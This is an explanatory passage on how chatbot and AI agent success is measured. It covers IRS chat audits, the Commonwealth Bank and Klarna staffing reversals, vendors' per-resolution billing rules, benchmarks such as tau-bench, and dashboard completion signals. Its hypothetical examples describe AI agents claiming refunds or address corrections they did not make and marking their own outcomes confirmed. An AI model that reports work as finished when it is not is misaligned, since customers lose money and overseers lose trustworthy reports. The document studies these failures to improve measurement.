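Including abandoned chats, 46 percent of chats were resolved. Leaving them out would raise that share to 58 percent and hide the largest change over the period, a rise in abandoned chats from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024. Managers thought long waits might be one reason for unresolved chats, along with rules that stopped representatives from discussing an account until the taxpayer had proved their identity.

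Even the 46 percent doesn't measure solved problems, because it includes people whom a representative sent elsewhere and who may never have got an answer. Conversely, some "disconnected" taxpayers may have read their answer and closed the window. The records were also poor. Representatives sometimes chose several codes or none, so the reports contained 22,628 more codes than chats. One report listed a representative as handling 603 chats at once, on a system that allowed three. TIGTA therefore declined to give a precise number of unresolved chats.

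TIGTA typed 53 words and phrases into the chatbot's search box in March 2025, and 44 of them got an inadequate answer or none. The chatbot did not recognise "Debit Card", for instance, and answered some terms with lines of programming code. The prepared conversations worked better, with 29 of 206 needing improvement.

The IRS had replied to the Taxpayer Advocate that it already surveyed chatbot users on whether they had got help with their issue. That may be true of its other chatbots, but the collection chatbot asked two questions about whether its information was helpful and told users that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When TIGTA asked for the answers, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them. The IRS had not offered a survey after live chats since September 2022.

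The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had already corrected the chatbot's broken links and weak answers and had begun formal reviews of the representatives' chats. But it promised only to study its data for possible measures of whether the service works, and then make recommendations.

In a 2023 plan, the IRS claimed that live chat was saving time for taxpayers and employees, and officials linked a fall in phone calls to the chatbots. The agency made live chat permanent in June 2025. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had done no analysis that could support the claim about time savings or the one about phone calls.

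## Staff cuts based on automation figures

Some companies have gone further than the IRS and cut jobs based on claims about how much work automation saves. A few later had to explain publicly why they wanted people back.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, began using an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. The bot works out what each caller wants and passes them to a specialist where necessary (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service employees. According to the Finance Sector Union, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

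Employees told the Finance Sector Union that calls were going up. According to the union's *WIN*, a notice to members, the bank was offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer phones. The bank would not disclose its call volumes, so in August the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank withdrew the cuts that month. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. Managers admitted to the union that they had not properly allowed for a months-long rise in calls. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between staying, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment.

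The reversal came about two months after the bot's launch, so the bank had little data when it announced the cuts. The Market Online reports that the bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, so that figure may have been a forecast with no data to support it.

Even if the fall was real, it was small. Microsoft, which built the bank's new contact-centre platform with it, puts the bank's phone traffic at 50,000 calls a day. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is less than 1 percent of the weekly total, so a 1 percent rise in demand would cancel it. The bank had 2,400 contact-centre staff, according to Information Age, so the 45 jobs were nearly 2 percent of that workforce. If staffing were proportional to calls, 2,000 calls a week would be the work of fewer than 20 people. The bank may also have counted the time saved on calls that the bot sorted before a person answered, which could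 explain some of the difference.

The bank and the union may not have disagreed about what the bot did. Suppose it handled 2,000 calls a week that employees would otherwise have taken, while customers made 5,000 more calls a week than before. The bank could correctly say that the bot saved its employees 2,000 calls a week, but they would still have 3,000 more to answer than before. An estimate of calls saved compares the workload with what it would have been without the bot, but staffing needs depend on how many calls are left, and the overtime was better evidence of that.

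Reversing the decision probably cost the bank little, because the employees could stay in their jobs. A year later, the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements.

The bank has continued to automate. According to Microsoft, about 84.6 percent of the bank's self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". Microsoft sells the platform and does not explain what counts as resolved. The platform includes Copilot Studio, which can record an implied resolution when a customer stops replying, so the figure may include people who gave up on the chat and phoned instead. *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* (Willing, 2026) reports that the bank is also spending A$140 million on upgrades to its digital, phone and branch services, including specialist support for complex problems. In *Bank bosses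 face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026), AAP expected the bank to have shed 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026, but did not separate jobs lost to AI from jobs moved overseas.

### Klarna's 700 representatives

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, made the best-known claim of this kind. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant based on OpenAI's technology, it published a set of results that OpenAI repeats on its own website:

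| Klarna's claim | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of customer service chats | How many customers had their problem solved |
| It did the work of 700 full-time representatives | How Klarna calculated the equivalent |
| Customers were as satisfied as with human representatives | Who answered the survey, and whether their problems were equally hard |
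| Repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent | Whether some customers gave up or used another channel |
| Customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11 | Whether the assistant got the simpler problems |
| Profit would improve by $40 million in 2024 | Whether the estimate allowed for customers lost through bad service |

These results are more informative than a containment rate alone because Klarna also tracked whether customers came back, which is close to measuring whether their problems were solved. But the assistant had been running for only a month. A customer whose refund failed to arrive might not have come back until the second month, too late to be counted in the 25 percent figure.

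Klarna could have claimed a higher figure than 700 representatives. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had replaced 11 minutes of one employee's time, the assistant would have done about 420,000 hours of work in a month, or the work of roughly 2,600 full-time employees. Klarna's lower number would make sense if its representatives handled several chats at once, or if the company assumed that many of the conversations would not otherwise have reached a person.

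In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reports. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 satisfaction scores, which equalled those of human representatives. Those scores may have come mostly from customers with simple questions, or the service may have got worse afterwards, but his remarks don't show which.

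Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again, but as freelancers. Many headlines treated this as a retreat from AI, but a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "still AI-first" and was otherwise not replacing employees who left. In OODAloop's *Klarna CEO*, Siemiatkowski called the headlines wrong and said AI was getting more of the customer service work. By November 2025, he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

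In February 2026 Siemiatkowski again said Klarna had "focused too much on cost". *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Siemiatkowski's plan for two tiers of service, with AI for basic requests and people for what he calls a VIP experience. Klarna was recruiting enthusiastic customers to work part-time from home, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof".

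He also said that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the assistant, and that the company had instead used fewer outsourced representatives and not replaced people who left. This may be true of Klarna's own payroll, but it leaves out the contractors' employees, who lost the work. The number 700 does not refer to people Klarna dismissed because of the assistant. The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) notes that Klarna had laid off about that many in 2022, before the assistant existed, and had blamed inflation and the economy.

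The cost of the new representatives did not undo Klarna's savings. The company reported in February 2026 that since the end of 2022 its headcount had fallen by 49 percent and its operating expenses by 8 percent, while revenue had grown by 104 percent. Klarna is therefore a better example of a company reporting good results for a service that its chief executive later judged too cheap than of automation failing to save money.

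### Ford's engineers and IBM's staff queries

In June 2026 the carmaker Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control worked less well than it expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*). *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) adds that Ford had let go of the engineers who used to do the quality checks, and that some of the 350 were former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

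Ford still credits AI with part of its recent gains in quality. The same week Poon spoke, the company ranked first among mainstream brands in a J.D. Power study of new cars, for the first time in sixteen years.

If a Ford inspection misses a fault, the car may come back under warranty or in a recall, and the company pays for the repair. A call centre has no such check on its mistakes.

IBM's automation seems to have worked better. Its AI agent for personnel matters answers 94 percent of employees' queries, according to Illingworth, and IBM is also tripling its graduate hiring. In 2025, Information Age had listed IBM, which automated much of its human resources division, among companies that rehired staff after automating. Both accounts can be right, because a company can keep a working AI agent and still need people for tasks the agent can't do.

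Answering a query doesn't always solve the problem, but there is some reason to trust IBM's 94 percent more than a similar figure from a shop. An employee whose pay is wrong will probably keep asking until someone corrects it, and IBM pays for the time this takes. A shopper with a small complaint can give up without the shop seeing any loss.

### Bank customers in "doom loops"

The union could challenge Commonwealth Bank because its members were answering the phones. They knew about customers who got past the bot or called back, but would not have heard from those who gave up. Some customers who give up complain to a regulator instead.

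In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees how banks and lenders treat the public, published *Chatbots in consumer finance*. The CFPB estimated that 98 million Americans had used one of these companies' chatbots in 2022, according to the law firm Katten. The report predicted that the companies would have "strong financial incentives" to replace help in person, by phone and by live chat.

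Compliance Week reports that the bureau received numerous complaints from people trying to dispute a transaction or fix an account problem. They had become stuck in "doom loops", in which the system kept repeating jargon or legal language and never let them reach a person. The bureau accepted that chatbots could resolve basic inquiries but concluded that "their effectiveness wanes as problems become more complex" (quoted in Inman, 2023).

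A customer who gives up in such a loop usually counts as contained, and she may also have lost money if she was disputing a charge. The bureau warned companies that a chatbot has to detect when a customer is exercising a legal right and respond accordingly.

Complaints show that these loops existed, but not how common they were. Many people who give up on a chatbot won't write to a federal agency, and those who do probably had more at stake than most. A bank could learn more by looking up the chats behind its own complaints. If its software had marked many of those chats as contained or resolved, the bank would know it was recording failures as successes, though not how many in total.

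Katten told its clients that the bureau would actively police the use of chatbots. It is unclear whether the bureau issued rules or took enforcement action after the report.

### Why reversals are easier to find

Commonwealth Bank's decision to cut 45 jobs made the news because the bank had to apologise. If the bot had worked and the employees had moved to other posts, few people outside the bank would have heard about it. Suppose that 100 companies cut staff after automating their customer service, and ten later reverse the decision. If journalists report eight of the ten reversals and nine of the other 90 cases, readers will see 17 cases, nearly half of them reversals, although only a tenth of the companies reversed their cuts.

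Companies' own publicity is biased in the opposite direction. Klarna announced its assistant's results after one good month and, according to Mitchell, has since deleted the press release. A company has little reason to announce that its results have worsened, and one that never checks whether customers got help won't know if they have. The 90 companies that did not reverse could therefore include some where customers were giving up unnoticed.

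Bringing people back does not prove that they solve more problems, either. In 2017, the Auditor General criticised Canada's tax agency for blocking calls. Years later, when judging its representatives, the agency still gave more weight to whether they kept to their shifts and breaks than to whether their answers were accurate and complete, according to the Government of Canada's *Opening Statement before the Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2025).

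Surveys could in principle correct for the selection of cases. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. This suggests that reversals are not limited to a handful of newspaper stories, but also that most of the companies had neither rehired workers nor regretted the decision. The figure combines rehiring with regret, and a company can regret the decision without reversing it.

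A survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, conducted in 2026 by SHL, which sells recruitment tests, is less believable. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that nearly one in five of the Americans said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. That share of all employed Americans would be about 30 million people. Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI-related job cuts worldwide in the tens of thousands. Even if Bussewitz's figure is far too low, the respondents must have understood the question more broadly than SHL intended, or the sample was very unlike the American workforce.

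## Attempts to count solved problems instead

Before cutting jobs, a company would want to know how many customers' problems its automation had solved. It can estimate this by tracking which customers come back, asking customers whether they got help, having a language model read the chats, or checking its own records for the outcome a customer wanted, such as a refund. Sellers of AI agents now charge clients based on some of these counts, so they have had to define "resolution" in writing.

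### Waiting to see who comes back

First-contact resolution is the share of problems solved in one contact, with no repeat contact about the same matter. A company can estimate it by choosing a time window and searching its records for a second contact from the same customer:

First-contact resolution rate = (customers who did not return within the window ÷ all customers who made contact) × 100

Measuring first-contact resolution removes the distortion from repeat calls. In the earlier example of containment pushed up to 78 percent, a long enough window for counting repeat calls would give a first-contact resolution rate of 60 percent, the share of customers whose problem the menu had solved.

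But the result depends heavily on the window. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company with one problem each, and it solves 700. Of the other 300 customers, 60 return within a day, another 90 within a week and another 50 within a month. The remaining 100 give up.

| Window | Customers who returned | First-contact resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 60 | 94% |
| 7 days | 150 | 85% |
| 30 days | 200 | 80% |

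The true figure is 70 percent, and no window will reach it, because the 100 people who gave up never contact the company again. A longer window also delays the figure and picks up more people who return about something else. If 40 of the 700 satisfied customers came back within the month with a new question, and the software couldn't tell it from the old one, the rate would fall to 76 percent, which is closer to the truth only because one error partly offsets another.

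A company that searches only its chats for repeat contacts also counts customers who switch channels as successes. If 50 of the 150 who return within a week phone instead of opening another chat, the seven-day rate rises from 85 to 90 percent. Zendesk's rules before May 2026, set out in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, treated one person's visits over several channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions.

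A window can also close before the customer knows anything is wrong. A customer who is promised a refund within seven business days may not complain for more than a week, but the AI agent vendors discussed below wait three days at most.

Slow staff can have the same effect. Zendesk's software can reply to a customer's email with suggested help articles. If the customer opened one and nobody wrote again for 72 hours, Zendesk counted an automated resolution. A client explained the problem in the forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (James, 2024). A customer writes early on Thursday, reads the article and still needs help, but the team is busy and doesn't answer until Monday morning. Zendesk credits the software, although an employee handled the request. The client had tested the feature on about 100 tickets and found that it had not resolved about 30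 percent of the tickets counted as resolved. Zendesk replied that staff and customers settle more than 90 percent of tickets within 72 hours, and promised to review the rule. That makes 72 hours a reasonable limit in an ordinary week, but during a backlog, slower replies from staff increase the number of resolutions credited to the software.

### Asking the customer

Customers know whether they got help, but the postal and Social Security surveys left out many of the people whose answers mattered most. A company can ask everyone who uses its chat window, but many will close it without replying. Counting only customers who say yes (confirmed resolutions) leaves out those who read their answer and left, but adding everyone who didn't reply (assumed resolutions) also includes people who gave up.

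Even an explicit confirmation can be wrong. Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin, accepts "Ok thanks" as confirmation, and a polite customer may type that before trying the advice. Several Zendesk clients in the forum thread reported tickets that closed as if customers had clicked "Yes, close my request", though the customers said they hadn't. One client suspected software that automatically opens links in emails. Another had ruled that out for one customer and said Zendesk's support staff could reproduce the fault. This client now sends an "are you sure" email after every automatic closure, and some customers reply that they never solved the ticket.

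### Four definitions of a billable resolution

In a survey of 830 software decision-makers, Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* found that 18.7 percent of enterprises were using outcome-based pricing in early 2026. In customer service, this usually means a charge for each resolution. The rules below come from Fin's and Zendesk's documentation, HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, and answers that Salesforce executive Prasad Raje gave Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*.

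| Seller | Charge per resolution | When silence becomes a resolution | Must a language model agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | After 24 hours | Not in the published rule |
| Zendesk | Comes out of the client's allowance | After 72 hours | Yes |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | $2 | After 2 hours in a chat, 10 minutes on the phone | Not in the published rule |
| HubSpot (Customer Agent) | $0.50 | After 72 hours | Not in the published rule |

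Intercom charges if Fin has given an answer and the customer either confirms that it helped or asks for nothing more. According to Intercom's documentation, a frustrated customer who just leaves counts as an assumed resolution, but there is no charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to an employee. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later month. It also doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question and the customer never replied. Microsoft's Copilot Studio similarly distinguishes between an AI agent that is waiting for the customer and one that isn't.

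Other details of the Intercom rule are less generous to the client. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, if a customer asks for a person, is asked for more information and doesn't reply, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it when one setting is on. The charge also stands if an employee steps in unasked to correct Fin's answer. Intercom Community's *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* records that Intercom told clients at an event that this would cancel the charge, then had to correct itself.

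The company has since begun billing for "outcomes", not only resolutions. According to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, these include transfers to an employee when the client has set up the transfer as the end of a procedure. The resolution rate excludes these transfers, so a client's bill and dashboard can show different totals.

Other people can easily leave out these conditions when they describe the price. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that clients pay only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue, and doesn't mention assumed resolutions.

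When Salesforce announced its Help Agent, it promised not to charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Raje described a narrower rule. A session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns of messages, the customer's last feedback is not explicitly negative, and the customer doesn't ask for a person. Explicitly positive feedback makes the session billable even if the customer does ask for one. The client can therefore still pay $2 for a customer who leaves unhappy without saying so. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

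HubSpot counts a resolution only if its AI agent has cited a source, such as a help article, or taken an action, such as resetting a password. Only the customer can prevent the charge, by asking for a person or using a phrase that the client has set to trigger a transfer. After 72 hours, a complaint or transfer request does not cancel the charge. If the customer replies to an email thread after that, the conversation reopens and HubSpot can charge for another resolution. If a customer received a useless article on Monday, wrote back on Friday, received another and gave up, HubSpot would count two resolutions and charge the client $1. HubSpot says it is charging for separate issues, but its published rule includes no test of whether the second issue is new.

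### Having a language model read the chat

After 72 hours without a message from the customer, Zendesk has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI agent resolved the request. Zendesk charges for chats that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". Atlassian also requires a model to judge the chat resolved (*About customer service agent resolutions*), although it does not yet charge for its AI agent.

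A grader like this can correct the worst fault of the silence rule. In marketing that criticizes its rivals, Zendesk describes a customer who reports a double charge. The AI agent replies, "Let me look into that", and the chat times out. A rule based on silence could count this as a success, but anyone reading the transcript can see that the agent never addressed the complaint.

In May 2026, a month after publishing that criticism, Zendesk changed the headline rate on its own dashboard. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives both formulas:

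Old rate = verified resolutions ÷ all conversations × 100

New rate = (contained resolutions + verified resolutions) ÷ all conversations × 100

Suppose a client has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified and 200 contained. The old rate is 40 percent and the new one is 60 percent, although the AI agent has not solved any more problems. The headline rate now includes chats that failed Zendesk's grading. Zendesk also applied the new definitions to conversations from the previous two years, so a chart of that period will not show a jump. The dashboard still lists the two kinds of resolution separately, and the bill hasn't changed, but a manager who reads only the headline rate is again seeing something close to a containment rate.

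The grader also evaluates only the text of the chat. If the AI agent writes that it has refunded $50, the chat looks the same whether or not the payment went through. And Zendesk has a stake in the result, because it runs both the AI agent and the grader and gets paid when the chat passes.

### What the seller and the buyer gain

A seller that charges per conversation earns as much from a useless chat as from a useful one. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1 per conversation to charging 50 cents per resolved conversation. At the 65 percent resolution rate reported in CMSWire's *HubSpot Shifts Breeze AI Agents to Pay-Per-Result Pricing*, HubSpot now earns about 33 cents per conversation. To earn more from the same number of chats, it has to raise the share that counts as resolved.

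The scheme is meant to reward HubSpot for better answers, but HubSpot would gain just as much if customers found it harder to ask for a person. Intercom's rule also rewards guessing. When a customer's request is unclear, Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin guesses wrong and she leaves, but nothing if Fin asks her to explain and she leaves. There is no evidence that either company designed its AI agent with these incentives in mind, but a client can't rule it out from the resolution rate.

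Paying for each resolution gives the buyer a reason to look for false successes, since someone has to check the bill. Clients in the Zendesk thread were reading transcripts because of the coming charges. Under a containment target, by contrast, the manager who reported the rate also benefited from a high one.

A company that pays for each resolution has less financial reason to check for false ones than the fee suggests. The Postal Service paid about $5.91 for a representative to handle a tracking call. If a company with the same costs pays 99 cents for a false resolution and the customer gives up, it still saves $4.92. If it finds the mistake and sends the next such customer to a representative, it saves the 99 cents but spends $5.91. The company has more reason to check if customers come back and reach a representative, because it then pays for both the resolution and the call.

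Where wages are low, companies can have an incentive to use employees instead of the AI agent. One Zendesk client in South Asia wrote that an employee could resolve a ticket for a quarter of the AI agent's price, so the company lost money on every chat the AI agent handled. Another client worried that a competitor could write a script to start and abandon thousands of chats, each adding $1.50 to the bill. A grader that reads the text should catch the crudest version of this abuse.

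Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts that buyers and sellers will haggle over definitions. Salesforce offers clients who dispute a charge the transcripts and session counts so they can check whether it applied its rules correctly. A client can win the dispute by showing that the customer asked for a human agent, but not by showing that the customer's problem was still unsolved.

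### Checking a second record

Some requests leave evidence outside the chat. If a customer asks for a refund, for example, the company can check its payment system to see whether one was issued. It can do this for every refund request that its AI agent marked as finished and count the refunds. This check catches refunds that the agent promised but never issued, but it misses refunds given to customers who weren't entitled to them. To find those, someone has to work out the correct result for each case.

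For *τ-bench* (tau-bench), researchers at Sierra, which sells customer service AI agents, specified the correct outcomes of a set of invented cases in advance (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model played the customer while an AI agent looked up and changed records under a company's rules. A program then compared the final database with the correct one. Whether the simulated customer sounded pleased did not affect the comparison.

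*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a fictional bank with 97 tasks and about 700 internal documents. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 uses of the bank's software tools. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the AI agent to freeze a card. Given her recent transactions, the bank's rules require the agent to cancel the card instead. An agent that froze it might leave a satisfied customer, a contained chat and a confirmed resolution, but it would fail the task because the database would be wrong.

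The benchmark also measures whether the AI agent gets the same task right repeatedly. The score pass^*k* is the probability of completing a task in every one of *k* separate attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on a given task, then:

pass^*k* = average of *p*^*k* over all tasks

Suppose one AI agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the other half, while another has an even chance of completing each task. Both score 50 percent on a single attempt. If a task counts only when the agent completes it on all four of four attempts, the first still scores 50 percent and the second scores about 6 percent. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always completes and leave the rest to employees, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

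In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that even leading models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. In retail, the models succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the tasks. AI agents have since come close to perfect scores on some of the older tests. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of technical support for a phone company.

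The banking tasks are harder. When Shi and colleagues published them in March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 25.5 percent on a single attempt. Even with the right documents, the best model managed only about 40 percent, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Sierra's later update, *τ-knowledge*, gives GPT-5.5 37.4 percent on a single attempt and 20.6 percent on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2 percent, so GPT-5.5 must get some tasks right almost every time and others almost never. In independent tests for Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. Some of the rise since Sierra's update may come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test.

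In a newer test, AI systems build a customer service agent from a company's records. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) report in *τ^τ-Bench* that agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9 percent of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2 percent for agents designed by experts. The AI builders wrote tests for their own agents, but the tests had the same gaps as the agents. A builder that misreads the refund policy, for instance, will also write tests that expect the wrong refund.

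Comparing databases doesn't work for every request. When a customer asks for her balance, the database should stay the same, so the comparison wouldn't catch an AI agent that told her the wrong figure. τ^τ-Bench therefore also checks what the agent told the customer. This still requires judging text, and the benchmark uses automated graders with written criteria for some of it.

The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers and contradictory rules, so an AI agent could do the right thing and still fail. Princeton also removed one set of airline results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions included examples from the test (Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*). Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in 2026, includes corrections to the older tasks. For the bank tasks,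 two reviewers who had not written them checked every expected result.

Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty airline tasks, scores AI agents on whether they get the same result on repeated attempts. The best agent is right 83.1 percent of the time and scores 0.77. An agent that is right only 32.1 percent of the time scores 0.69, while one that is right 80.8 percent of the time scores 0.65. An agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time, so consistency means little without accuracy. The pass^*k* score avoids this problem by counting only repeated successes.

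### One thousand refund requests

Suppose 1,000 customers, all entitled to a refund, ask an AI agent for one. The table shows how four rules would score these same chats if the language model read the text without mistakes and nobody came back before the waiting period ended.

| What happened | Chats | Customer asks for nothing more | Language model passes the text | Customer confirms | Refund is in the records |
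|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issues the refund and the customer says thanks | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| The agent only says it issued the refund, and the customer says thanks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The agent issues the refund and the customer leaves silently | 350 | 350 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| The agent only says it issued the refund, and the customer leaves silently | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
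| The agent sends a link to the refund policy and the customer leaves silently | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The customer asks for a person | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Resolved** | **1,000** | **800** | **650** | **200** | **500** |

The reported success rate is 80, 65, 20 or 50 percent, depending on the rule. At 99 cents per resolution, the bill would be $792, $643.50, $198 or $495.

The language model excludes the 150 customers who received only a link, but it counts the 150 whose refund never happened, because nothing in the text shows the failure. Counting only confirmed resolutions gives the lowest figure, yet 50 of them, a quarter, are still failures. It also misses 350 customers who got their money and saw no need to say so.

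The payment records give the right count here only because every customer was entitled to a refund. If 60 of those who received the link had bought something that the company doesn't refund, pointing them to the policy may have been the correct response, but a search for refunds would count all 60 as failures. To count these cases, the company would need to work out the correct result for each customer, as was done for τ-bench.

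### Where graders and customers disagree

Zendesk's rules explain when its language model grades a chat, but give no figure for how often customers disagree with the grade. The nearest evidence comes from clients who checked its counts by hand during a trial in 2024, when Zendesk was still correcting them. Their comments survive in a copy of the forum thread under Shawna11 (2024), in *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*

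One client found that the customer had just left in about 60 percent of its "automated resolutions." Another read examples and thought only 10 percent were real resolutions. A third had 2,100 automated resolutions in 30 days, but customers had confirmed only 401, or 19 percent. This client also reviewed 192 from one week and found at least 40 percent bad enough that an employee who handled them that way would need a serious talk. If that week was typical and the bad ones all failed, between 19 and 60 percent of this client's automated resolutions were real.

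These clients faced a price rise, so they had reason to count strictly, and clients with no complaint had less reason to post. Zendesk conceded part of the point. It said it had been counting chats that ended with the AI agent failing to understand the customer, and that it had released a fix. The figures are therefore better evidence against the early counting rule than against the current grader.

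A client could test the current grader by asking a random sample of customers whose chats passed, and another of customers whose chats failed, whether their problems were solved. Suppose 100 from each group reply. Of those whose chats passed, 20 say their problem remains, and of those whose chats failed, 30 say theirs was solved. The grader's results differ from the customers' answers for 50 of the 200 chats. Yet the grader's total of 100 solved problems is close to the customers' total of 110, because most of the errors cancel out. This grader would be good enough for estimating a success rate, but not for deciding which customers still need a call.

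## How dashboards count tasks completed by AI agents

Companies also give AI agents work that has no customer at the other end, such as writing software, updating sales records or watching for problems while a new AI model trains. A manager with thousands of these tasks under way can't read through them all, so she relies on a dashboard that shows how many tasks the agents took on and how many they finished. The dashboard turns those counts into a task completion rate:

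Task completion rate = (tasks recorded as finished ÷ tasks given to AI agents) × 100

The rate depends on what makes the software record a task as finished. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a list of 200 customers who have moved and asks it to correct their addresses. The agent corrects 180, overlooks 20 and reports that it has updated them all. A dashboard might use any of five signals to decide whether this task is finished:

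| Signal | What it depends on | Would the task count as finished? |
|---|---|---|
| The run ended without an error | The program stopped normally | Yes |
| The agent said it was done | The agent's final message | Yes |
| A model grader agreed | A language model's reading of the agent's messages and actions | Yes, unless the grader counts the corrections |
| Nobody objected | No complaint within a set time | Yes, unless one of the 20 customers complains in time |
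| An independent check passed | A program that compares the customer records with the list | No |

Only the independent check is sure to catch the missing addresses, but it covers only what its designers thought to compare. If the agent had corrected all 200 addresses but erased the customers' phone numbers, a check of the addresses would still pass. The cruder signals can also show a failure when the work was done correctly. If the program crashed just after correcting the last address, a dashboard that counts runs ending without an error would show a failure, although every record was right.

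### Counting steps instead of tasks

Some of the largest published figures aren't based on any of these signals. Salesforce introduced the Agentic Work Unit in February 2026. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) describes it as one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent, such as a decision made, a record updated or a workflow triggered. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* also calls it a discrete task, but counts a unit whenever an agent processes a prompt, completes a chain of reasoning or invokes a tool. That definition makes each unit a single step, and most tasks take several steps.

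An agent that struggles can therefore produce more units than one that works well. Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 refund requests, and only tool calls count as units. The first agent makes three calls per request, to look up the order, check the policy and issue the refund, and it gets 900 refunds right. The second often opens the wrong order and starts again, so it averages eight calls per request, and it gets 600 right. The worse agent produces 8,000 units, compared with 3,000 for the better one.

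Salesforce says the unit measures the "total volume of work" on its platform, which is fair if work means steps taken. Its *Agentic Enterprise Index* introduces the unit as a measure of "activity", which is also accurate. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports that the company designed the unit to measure output and impact, but the definition doesn't capture impact, or even require that the tool did what the agent called it to do.

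The work unit is still a better measure than the token count it replaces. AI companies often boast of how many tokens (words or fragments of words) their models process. A long-winded agent uses more tokens than a concise one to do the same job, so counting tokens rewards waste more directly than counting actions does. Salesforce also tracks the ratio of work units to tokens, which it wants to increase. A low ratio can reveal an agent that writes pages of reasoning before doing anything, but the ratio also rises if an agent repeats an action that needs few tokens.

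By the end of the first quarter of its financial year, Salesforce had counted 3.8 billion units, 1.6 billion of them in that quarter. CustomerThink's *The Illusion of Value*, a critical commentary, gives 771 million for the previous quarter. Customer service agents produced 232 million of the 1.6 billion, about one in seven. The growth is good evidence that Salesforce's clients are using its agents much more, but it doesn't show how many of the clients' tasks the agents completed, because the figures include neither the number of tasks nor their outcomes.

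OpenAI publishes a similar figure about its own staff. In October 2026, its researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The newsletter notes that running time measures activity and is, by itself, weak evidence of quality. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as an agent that spends eight hours fixing a fault.

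### Taking the agent's word

Microsoft's Copilot Studio uses several signals. For implied resolutions, described earlier, it counts the lack of an objection as success. If developers let the AI agent decide when to mark an outcome as "confirmed", a confirmed resolution may be only the agent's own claim that it finished.

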